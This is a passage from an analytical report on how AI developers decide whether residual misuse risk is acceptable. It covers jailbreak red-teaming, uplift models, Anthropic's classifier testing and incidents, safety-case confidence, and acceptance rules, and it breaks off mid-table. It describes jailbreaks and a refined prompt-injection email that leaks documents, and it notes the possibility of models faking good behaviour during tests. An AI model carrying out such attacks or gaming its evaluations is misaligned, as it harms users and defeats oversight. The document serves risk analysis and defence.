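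The daily updates need an adjustment too. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole request set before the next update, while a novice can use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes sooner.

### From effort to added harm

An effort curve doesn't show whether 20 or 200 extra hours would stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues answer that with a model of uplift, the harm a system adds beyond what would occur without it:

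U = R(post) − R(none).

R(post) is the expected harm per year with the guarded model available, and R(none) is the expected harm without any model. Each has the form

R = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the average harm from a success. *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long attackers keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Only *p* differs between the two scenarios.

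The paper's equation for R(none) appears to contain a misprint. It uses *p*_pre, the chance of success with the unguarded model, but under the paper's definitions it should use *p*_none, the chance with no model. Anyone who used the equation as printed would subtract the unguarded model's risk from the guarded model's. Because the paper assumes that safeguards can only slow attackers down, the calculated uplift could never be above zero, and every system would pass.

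The effort curves enter through another equation:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. Evading safeguards adds *E*(*r*) days. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 20 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 50 with safeguards as on day 30 without them. If the delay builds up evenly and the attacker gives up after 40 days, they will have 48 answers and the same chance of success as on day 24 without safeguards. In this risk model, safeguards reduce risk only because some attackers give up before they succeed.

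A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of harm, and the developer will accept an uplift of up to 100 units a year.

| | Average chance of success | Expected harm a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 100 units | None |
| Unguarded model | 5% | 500 units | 400 units |
| Guarded model | 1.5% | 150 units | 50 units |

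The unguarded model fails and the guarded one passes. The total harm with the guarded model is 150 units, but the developer is accountable only for the 50 units that the model adds.

The margin is narrower than it looks. If the guarded chance of success were 2.1% instead of 1.5%, the uplift would be 110 units and the developer couldn't release the model. Nobody can measure a difference that small in the success rate of something that has hardly ever happened. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and advise caution when a decision is sensitive to its details.

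They recommend choosing inputs that overstate the risk. With 15 attempts a year and a 1.6% chance of success, the uplift is 90 units, and the safety case still holds. But pessimism about every input adds up quickly. Doubling the attempts and the harm and raising the chance of success to 2% gives 400 units, which would block a model whose best-estimate uplift is 50. The researchers warn that such a method would end up "crying wolf". For the baseline, the cautious choice is a low estimate, because a higher estimate of success without the model makes the uplift smaller.

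The risk model assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, much as The Open Group's standards treat FAIR's factors as independent. If a helpful AI model encouraged twice as many people to try, the guarded risk would be 300 units and the uplift 200, even with the same safeguards. A developer could allow for this by using a larger *a* for the world with the AI model, but it would have to guess how much larger.

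### When a universal jailbreak appears after release

Far more people attack a model after its release than before, so Clymer's hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working throughout the deployment and gives it enough time to spend months on one idea and enough money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

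To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that removes all protection. In the simulation, risk rises gradually because attempts take a long time and most attackers are at an early stage. In the example they plotted, risk took three months to cross the threshold.

The three-month figure depends on the inputs chosen for that example. In the invented calculation above, the uplift would climb from 50 units towards 400 and cross 100 only a seventh of the way up. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic.

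The month starts when the developer notices the problem. A developer that took more than two months to notice would have used up its margin before it began to respond.

This approach suits slow harms, where an attacker needs many requests. Clymer and colleagues say that a case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests are enough, and they leave that problem open. Anthropic's 2025 report has the same weakness. Anthropic assumes that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, but acknowledges that someone might get a usable plan in a short time and that protection would be weaker in that case. The email firm's leak is also a fast harm, since one successful message is enough to cause it.

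### The tree of claims

Clymer and colleagues organize all this under one claim, that the guarded assistant doesn't add more risk than the threshold. The current estimate being below the threshold supports this claim, as do ten other claims, directly or indirectly.

| Claim | What supports it in the example |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk only through the route under study | Experts' reading of capability tests |
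| The request set represents what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| The safeguards in the test are a cautious stand-in for those in use | The only difference is more frequent updates, which experts think wouldn't affect a novice |
| Testers are more skilled than novices and have good reason to try | Hiring criteria, bonuses and no shares |
| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Reasons to think it has no motive, and not enough skill, to fake good behaviour |
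| The time added for bans is a cautious estimate | The second team's results and expert judgement |
| The uplift model overstates current risk | Expert judgement |
| The simulation overstates how fast risk would grow | Expert judgement |
| The developer corrects problems within a month | Its own policy |
| The safeguards stay in place | Its own commitments, and a belief that no outsider is likely to remove them |

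Expert judgement supports six of the ten claims, and the developer's own promises support two more. An opponent could fairly say that the tree makes guesses look like engineering, but it also shows where the guesses are. Someone who doubts the request set can challenge the claim about it without disputing the rest, which is harder to do with a statement such as "we consider the risk low".

Some of the evidence also goes out of date. The claim that models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests is based on research from 2024, so a developer making this case now would need new tests.

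### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's documents from 2025 and 2026 contain much of the evidence such a tree needs, but no uplift calculation. In 2025 the company aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. The main obstacle is a set of classifiers that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

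| System under test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers, invited testers | 405 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Later classifiers, public challenge | 339 people got past the first of eight questions | Four answered all eight, after 50 hours on average |
| Fable 5, before its release in June 2026 | Thousands of hours by several organisations | No universal jailbreak |
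| Opus 5, July 2026 | About 116 hours by two companies, plus automated attacks | One task completed, no new universal jailbreak |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the public challenge used questions about chemical weapons and the Opus 5 test used hacking tasks. The 50 hours also leaves out everyone who failed, so it understates the total effort behind each success. If universal jailbreaks of Opus 5 turned up at a constant rate, 116 hours without a new one would rule out only average waits shorter than about 39 hours. Anthropic can partly rely on the longer testing of Fable 5, since the two models' safeguards are nearly the same.

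The claim that the tested safeguards represent the deployed ones was a problem from the start. Anthropic acknowledged that its deployed classifiers were smaller than those in the public challenge and that it had set them to block fewer harmless requests. It responded with an automated comparison on known attacks, in which the version due for release blocked 98.3% and an earlier, heavily tested version blocked 93.1%. These results are reassuring about known attacks but provide little evidence of how the release version would handle new ones.

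The safeguards have kept changing since. By February 2026 Anthropic had raised its top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000, which strengthens the safety case. In 2025 it had listed offline monitoring as a possible way to spot jailbreaks in use, but by February it had given this less priority because it hadn't found the results useful enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change that made biology questions send users to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users had good reason to want this change, but red-teaming hours from June don't automatically apply to the August version.

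The evidence on speed of response is stronger. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of past jailbreaks and cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. One day in five is 73 days a year, so the argument depends heavily on attackers needing uninterrupted help for weeks.

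### Two tests of the case after release

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. The company had said at launch that such jailbreaks would happen. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

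Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak provided no uplift over the other models it tried. The jailbreak had produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all of those models, including much weaker ones, could produce it too.

The comparison depends on the baseline. Clymer's equations compare the guarded model with a world without an AI assistant, and Anthropic's 2025 report compared its models with the tools that attackers had in 2023. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted in July 2026 instead compares a jailbreak with whatever tools exist at the time. That baseline is sensible for deciding which report to deal with first, but as a standard for release it would let every developer cite the others' models to claim almost no uplift while the total risk rose. In the invented calculation, a rival model that gave attackers a 1.4% chance of success would reduce the guarded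 model's uplift from 50 units to 10. Anthropic addresses this in its February report, where it says its risk rating holds both for what its own models add and for an industry in which every developer behaves as Anthropic does.

The other test concerned the last claim in the tree, that the safeguards stay in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

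In February, during that gap, Anthropic rated this category of risk "very low but not negligible". It now rates the risk low, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) links the change to the gap. The example case would have missed the same problem, because it supports that claim with the developer's commitments and the low chance that outsiders would remove the safeguards. Neither covers a route that the developer has overlooked. An automatic check that the filters are running on every route would be better evidence, and it could have found the gap in days instead of eleven months.

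### Nimrod and the search for good news

A team trying to show that its own system is safe tends to notice evidence that supports that conclusion. The standard example is the loss of an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), written by the judge who led the inquiry, gives the cause as leaking fuel that caught fire on an exposed hot pipe.

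The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books) quotes the inquiry's findings that the case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". People assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as a formality. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. QinetiQ's involvement wasn't enough to expose the errors.

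AI developers can make the same mistake with a model that thousands of hours of red-teaming have failed to break, even without a record of 30 years of uneventful flights. They also have more to lose from a delay than a ministry does.

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit job of finding "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or an argument might not hold. Outsiders with this job succeed by finding a fault, unlike those asked only to review a document. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did something similar in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Reviewers with access to unpublished material concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. This shows that an outside reviewer can publicly reject a developer's argument, although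 the section wasn't about misuse and METR's finding doesn't mean that the risk is high.

Challengers can also be automated. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that an automated red team, tested on eight biology questions and three generations of classifiers, matched or beat the best human bounty entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. This speed makes continuous testing much more practical. The results also undermine effort curves based on people working by hand, because attackers may soon have similar tools. Clymer's rules already let testers use any AI model that a novice could, so a developer that follows those rules should see its curves fall as such tools spread.

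### How sure the developer is

A claim that uplift is below 100 units a year doesn't include how likely the developer thinks the claim is to be wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts sun and has been right 19 times out of 20 can add that they are 95% confident. That figure describes how reliable the forecaster is, and it would still be needed if the forecast were a probability.

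They tried to calculate such a figure for a small piece of the cyberattack case, with seven components that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%, and 0.993 to the seventh power is also about 95%.

The ten claims in Clymer's tree would each need about 99.5% confidence for confidence in the whole to reach 95%. At a more believable 95% each, confidence in the whole would be 60%. It is hard to see how anyone could be 99.5% sure that a list of requests represents what future attackers will ask.

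The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. It treats the claims as independent and assumes that the case fails if any one of them does. The estimates in Clymer's tree are deliberately cautious, so the true risk can stay below the threshold even if a claim is slightly wrong. Barrett and colleagues also suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that it still has support if one of them fails. The email firm could do this by limiting outgoing mail and also keeping its most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach.

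A developer can also make a weaker claim with more confidence. To use invented figures, it might be 60% sure that uplift is below 100 units and 90% sure that it is below 300. Someone deciding on a release needs both claims, because a 10% chance of more than 300 units could matter more than the likely case.

To get probabilities for individual claims, Barrett's team had language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate. They found credible numbers very hard to get, and valued the exercise more for improving the case than for the numbers. It helps a developer choose which doubt to investigate first, by comparing how much each one weakens the conclusion, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. They recommend using a diagram, where possible, to show confidence to executives without a technical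 background. If Clymer's tree showed confidence this way, a manager could quickly see that the claim about the request set rests on expert judgement alone.

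## Deciding what counts as secure enough

The email firm has estimated how often it would lose documents and what each loss would cost, but it has no rule for whether that risk is acceptable. ISO's standards let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, and FAIR produces a loss figure without a threshold to compare it to. A developer needs a threshold before it can write the top claim of a safety case.

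Six rules from safety regulation, economics and security engineering could fill the gap. They give different answers for the same assistant, so the firm should choose its rule before it sees the answers. (The firm's limits and costs are invented, like the rest of the example.)

### A fixed limit on harm

The most direct rule is a maximum for the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such limits risk thresholds and gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For UK nuclear plants, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

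Suppose the email firm will accept no more than a 5% chance a year of losing $1 million or more through the assistant. To check this, it needs a forecast of attacks and a range of losses, which its FAIR analysis supplies. The chance is 22% without treatment, so the assistant fails, but the outgoing-mail limit lowers it to 2.5%, which passes. However, the 2.5% is based on one targeted campaign every two years. The chance exceeds 5% if there is more than about one campaign a year, and the assessors' own range goes up to two a year.

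The firm could instead limit its expected loss, say to $100,000 a year. With the outgoing-mail limit in place, the expected loss is $27,400 a year if the assessors treat every targeted loss as $1 million. If they use the heavy-tailed distribution with a median of $1 million, it rises to about $132,000, so the assistant fails this test. But the chance of losing $1 million or more falls from 2.5% to 1.2%, because half the losses are now smaller than that. A manager who chose the type of limit after seeing these figures could therefore make the assistant pass or fail.

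The limit also has to cover the total risk. Three scenarios that each have a 4.5% chance would all pass a 5% limit, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 13%. Koessler and her co-authors describe how US regulators addressed this for rocket launches by replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

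### As low as reasonably practicable

UK safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that doesn't start from a number. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, explains the test in *ALARP "at a glance"*. The test comes from a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

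In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an organisation adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it adopts the measure even if the costs are somewhat higher than the benefits. HSE illustrates this with two easy cases, in which £1 million is plainly too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

To apply the test, the email firm lists the measures it hasn't yet taken, with the cost and benefit of each. The outgoing-mail limit costs $60,000 a year and prevents about $247,000 in losses, so the firm adopts it. Keeping the most sensitive folders out of the assistant's reach would cost $50,000 a year in lost convenience and prevent half of the remaining targeted losses, or $12,500. The cost is four times the benefit, and the firm has to decide whether that is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no formula for this,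 but it allows a larger disproportion when the risk is larger.

HSE settles most cases by asking whether the employer follows good practice, meaning controls that HSE has recognised after discussion with industry. A new technology may have no recognised good practice. HSE also warns against treating a control as compulsory just because a few careful employers use it. The ALARP rule is less demanding than its name suggests, since harm still happens when risk is ALARP. Operators of major chemical sites have a legal duty to take "all measures necessary", and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* interprets even that as ALARP.

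Critics call the principle vague and say that it makes organisations too cautious and holds back innovation. It can also be too lenient, because a large risk passes if every remaining measure is very expensive. Many industries therefore set a ceiling above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and apply ALARP only below it. The email firm could use its 5% limit as the ceiling. It would be applying ALARP voluntarily, because the legal duty protects people's health and safety, which a leaked merger plan usually doesn't threaten.

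### No worse than what came before

European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It says that a new system must not bring more risk than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI developers increasingly reason in a similar way, estimating how much risk a model adds to some baseline.

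The evidence needed is a test of the old arrangement against the same kind of attacker. At the email firm, staff read their own mail, and strangers can trick them too. Suppose the red team sends 200 employees an invented request for a confidential document and ten comply. That is 5%, with a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The assistant's rate for emails written without feedback was 3.0%, with an interval of about 0% to 6.2%. The assistant looks slightly better, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure. The refined email's 60% is far higher than the staff's 5%, but a fair comparison would also give the testers 40 hours to refine a request to the staff.

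A bigger problem is that the assistant doesn't replace the staff, who will still read mail and can be tricked, so the firm would have both risks. The rule works best where the new control replaces the old one, as when Claude Code's auto mode takes over from people who click through permission requests. Even then, those people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so doing better than them is a weak standard.

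Averages also don't show that people and software fail differently. A request that fools one employee may make the next one suspicious, and that person can warn the others. But a refined email that works on one copy of the assistant will probably work on all 2,000.

Developers of frontier models don't agree on the baseline for judging risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that they use human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. If the baseline rises, it can hide growth in total risk, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks has this problem. Koessler and colleagues add that a company could justify recklessness by predicting that its competitors will be reckless.

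### Too expensive to attack

A thief has no financial reason to break into something if doing so costs more than the contents are worth. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed rating software by its "cost to break", which a firm can estimate by raising a reward until somebody reports a new flaw. To decide whether the software is secure enough, the firm also has to estimate what an attacker would gain.

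The email firm's expert testers needed 40 hours to refine the email, which cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. With the outgoing-mail limit, 5% of targeted campaigns cause a loss. If a merger plan is worth $200,000 to an attacker, a campaign brings in $10,000 on average, so the attack is still profitable and the assistant fails. It would pass only if fewer than 3% of campaigns caused a loss. The calculation doesn't apply to attackers who want revenge or publicity more than money.

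Other industries have long rated products by how much effort they resist, without promising that they are unbreakable. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), or UL 687, classifies safes by which tools they resist and for how long. The classes listed by UL (2009) run from TL-15, which resists tools on its door for 15 minutes, to TXTL-60X6, which resists torches, explosives and tools on its door and body for 60 minutes. AmSec's *AmVault TL 15 TL 30 High Security Safe Catalog* states that the label for a 30-minute safe indicates only a "moderate degree of protection", and lists the insurance class that each rating qualifies for.

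The test deliberately favours the attacker. Safe and Vault Store, a dealer, explains that testers have the blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, so a real burglar would need longer. Ratings can also differ by type of attack. A US government Class 5-V vault door resists forced entry for 10 minutes of one person's work, covert entry for 30 minutes, and surreptitious entry, which leaves no visible trace, for 20 hours.

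Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, does something similar with points. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* names the five factors in "attack potential": the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips and devices, gives scales for four of them, with up to 19 points for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 10 for opportunity. The attack on the email assistant took a week (1 point) and needed experts (at most 8), but it used only public knowledge, a copy that anyone could buy and ordinary computers, which add no points. The total is at most 9 points, in the scheme's lowest band.

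A successful attack is easier to repeat on software than on a safe. A burglar who has learned to open a TL-30 safe in 35 minutes still has to spend 35 noisy minutes on the next one, while someone with a working email can send it to every company that uses the same assistant. If 100 companies do, the cost per victim falls from $6,000 to $60, and the attack pays even if only 0.03% of campaigns succeed. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic". Smartcard scoring partly allows for this by giving separate points for finding an attack and for using it afterwards. An AI red team could do the same and report 40 expert hours for finding the email and a few minutes, with no expertise, for sending it.

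An effort rating for software also loses value as attackers' tools improve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways AI helps attackers, including by letting them make more attacks in the same time and with less skill. If automation halved the cost of developing the email every year, it would fall from $6,000 to $750 in three years. Unlike a safe maker, a vendor can update every copy of an assistant overnight, but this helps only after somebody notices the attack.

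### When more protection stops paying

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb looked at the problem from the defender's side in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let *v* be the probability of a loss with no extra protection, *L* the size of the loss, and *S*(*z*, *v*) the probability after spending *z*. The firm chooses the *z* that maximises

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]·*L* − *z*,

which is the expected loss prevented minus the cost of preventing it. Spending is worthwhile until the next dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. For two broad families of *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without protection. Other researchers later constructed functions for which it does, so the 37% is a rough guide.

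For the email firm, 37% of $274,000 is about $101,000 a year. The outgoing-mail limit costs $60,000, so it passes easily. Blocking the sensitive folders fails because it costs $50,000 and saves $12,500, though under ALARP the firm might have to block them anyway. The result also depends on the assumed size of the losses. With the heavy-tailed distribution, blocking the folders saves $65,000 a year, which makes it worthwhile.

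The firm can use this rule to decide how much to spend, but not whether to release the assistant. If the mail limit cost $300,000 a year, the firm would reject it under this rule and keep the 22% chance of a $1 million loss. It would have to weigh the assistant's benefits against that risk separately. Like FAIR, the calculation omits losses to anyone outside the firm. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions with high uncertainty, partly because it can't easily account for harms that nobody can price.

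### A tolerable worst case

Under the last rule, the firm assumes the attack succeeds and asks what the attacker could then do. If fixed limits outside the model keep the worst outcome tolerable, the firm can accept the assistant without estimating how often attacks succeed.

In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated and advises designing systems with this in mind. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has more authority than the person who tricks it into acting. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so organisations can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

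He recommends planning as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use, and relying on limits that don't involve a language model. One simple limit, which he takes from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to give a model reading someone's text no more privileges than that person has. The email assistant would then lose access to confidential documents whenever it read mail from outside. That would stop the attack in the firm's scenario, but it would also prevent the assistant from using those documents to answer a client.

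With only the outgoing-mail limit, the assistant fails this test even though it met the 5% limit. An attacker in full control of the assistant could put a merger plan in a calendar invitation, or send it to an approved address after breaking into that mailbox. If the firm extends the limit to every channel and blocks the sensitive folders, the worst leak is a less important document going to an approved address, which the manager may tolerate. Showing this requires a list of the assistant's permissions and a test of each limit, but not an attack success rate.

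Under this rule, someone still has to decide what is tolerable, a limit can contain a mistake, and every limit makes the assistant less useful. The rule also works much better for agents than for chatbots that might explain how to make a weapon. When the answer itself is dangerous, a developer can't set a simple fixed limit on it, because the filters that check answers are usually AI models that can also fail.

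### Whether falling success rates change the answer

The strongest evidence against the NCSC's pessimism is that models have improved. The share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts Anthropic's results with OpenAI's statement in December that prompt injection might never be fully solved. It also reports that, without extra safeguards, browser attacks succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 (0.93%) than against Opus 5 (3.7%), so the choice of model matters as well as the safeguards.

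These results weaken the case for treating every language model as equally easy to fool, but they don't refute David C's claim that nobody can rule attacks out. A large enough improvement could lead a firm with a fixed limit on harm to approve a system it would otherwise refuse. Better models change little for a firm that plans for the worst case, because one successful attack is enough to cause it.

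Even under a fixed limit, repeated tries can offset much of the improvement, as in the firm's FAIR analysis. If a new model cut the refined email's success rate from 60% to 6%, at least one of ten independent tries would still succeed in 46% of targeted campaigns. The expected targeted loss would be $115,000 a year, compared with $25,000 for the old model with the outgoing-mail limit.

### Reducing risk without probabilities

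*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues more broadly against depending on estimated rates. Probabilistic risk analysis multiplies the frequency of each possible event by its consequence and adds up the results. That works if analysts can list the events and estimate their frequencies. With language models they often can't do either, and an adaptive attacker will look for the event they left out.

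Their alternative is a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military planning and other fields, which they divide into five groups:

| Group | What it involves | What the email firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Designs that survive surprises, such as safety margins and barriers between parts | Use separate programs to read outside mail and to send documents |
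| Reactive | Detecting trouble early and containing it | Suspend the assistant after several blocked messages |
| Formal | Systematic searches for ways to fail | Work through every tool and ask how someone could misuse it |
| Counter-adversarial | Measures aimed at an opponent who adapts, including deception | Plant decoy documents that raise an alarm when opened |
| Multi-stage | Decisions that leave room to learn | Release the assistant to 50 staff before the other 1,950 |

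A reactive strategy suits the attack on the email assistant particularly well. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed attempts to use a tool can reveal an attack early. Defenders lose this warning if the attacker can practise on a private copy, as the firm's red team did.

Evidence for the catalogue is limited. When Gutfraind and a colleague applied it to a system that sometimes made up facts, they judged 15% of the strategies to be highly promising and new to the project. The team had already considered or adopted another 31%. This shows that the catalogue can produce ideas, but not that those ideas reduce risk. The study also didn't cover attacks. Gutfraind and Bier acknowledge that overlapping safeguards add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also expect probabilistic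 methods to become more cost-effective as data accumulates.

The catalogue's more basic limit for a risk owner is that it helps a firm decide what to build but not when to stop building. A firm that avoids probabilities still needs an acceptance rule, and of the six rules, the tolerable worst case depends least on probabilities.

### How the EU Code of Practice handles acceptance

Developers of the most capable models can't use the email firm's limits, because their worst cases include mass casualties. In the EU, the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the code's drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies and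 wanted regular reviews, for example every two years.

A developer that signs the Code has to work through four steps before it releases a model:

1. It defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of the risk itself are an optional addition.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why that keeps them acceptable.
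3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed what it can already do, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it completes half of the dangerous planning tasks in a test, and the model being assessed completes 42%. If better prompting could plausibly add ten percentage points, the developer should treat the tier as reached. Red-team results matter most for the third kind of error, since they show how easily attackers get past the safeguards.

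The developer reports its reasons to the EU's AI Office, including the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, the Code requires risk to be acceptable but doesn't set a level. The developer must estimate probability and severity, but can give an answer as loose as "moderate". Two companies can therefore accept very different risks and both follow the Code.

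Developers' practice has been weaker than the Code's text. Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the Code's drafting groups, and her co-authors found that developers often omit safety margins. For some developers, reaching a threshold means stopping, while for others it means adding safeguards. Most also judge each risk separately and don't explain how they would judge the total risk.

### The argument over numerical thresholds

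Capability tiers like the Code's are a substitute for limits on harm. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should define those limits too, for three reasons. A limit on expected deaths or damage applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can't unknowingly be strict about one and lax about the other. Like ISO's risk criteria, a limit set in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result. And a regulator that fixes the permitted harm can leave the choice of safeguards open, which matters when safeguards are changing quickly.

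Their main objection to their own proposal is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A strict limit also rewards low estimates, so a company that can no longer argue about how much risk is acceptable may argue about the inputs to the estimate instead. In the invented safety-case calculation, changing the assumptions moved the estimated uplift from 50 units to 400. The threshold was 100, so whoever chose the assumptions would have determined whether the estimate exceeded it.

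Older industries don't share a single risk threshold that AI developers could copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer also couldn't prove compliance with a clean safety record, because showing that a yearly risk is below one in a million would take about three million years without an accident, by the rule of three. Engineers in mature industries estimate such risks from the known failure rates of components, but AI models don't have components of that kind.

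Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend a compromise, in which companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. Someone still has to estimate how much harm a given capability would lead to, but they do it earlier, when outsiders have more time to criticise the estimate and there is less pressure from a launch date.

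Two years later, little had changed in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting a risk tolerance because it had not defined terms such as "severe harm". The assessment recommended expressing the maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that most thresholds were still qualitative or based on capabilities. They cited phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. California's SB 53 is more specific about severity, defining catastrophic risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it sets no limit on the probability of such an event.

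Jackson's group wants to calculate the missing probabilities with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Unlike multiplying the factors together, a network can represent a defence that makes a later stage of an attack harder. But five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45, and experts struggle to give reliable figures for even a few. For now, a numerical threshold is more useful for exposing a developer's assumptions than for making the decision automatically.

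### Matching the criteria to the methods

A risk owner can combine the rules. The email firm could apply the worst-case rule to merger plans, its 5% limit to the total risk, and ALARP to the choice of further safeguards. With both the outgoing-mail limit and the folder block, the chance of losing $1 million or more would be 4.9% even at two targeted campaigns a year, the top of the assessors' range. Meeting the 5% limit across that range is a better reason to pay for the folder block than the $12,500 it saves on average.

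The methods can also be combined. Jackson and colleagues describe safety cases as a way to organise the results of risk models into an argument, not to produce estimates. They caution that FAIR was designed for human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable.

| Criterion | ISO risk management | FAIR | Safety case |
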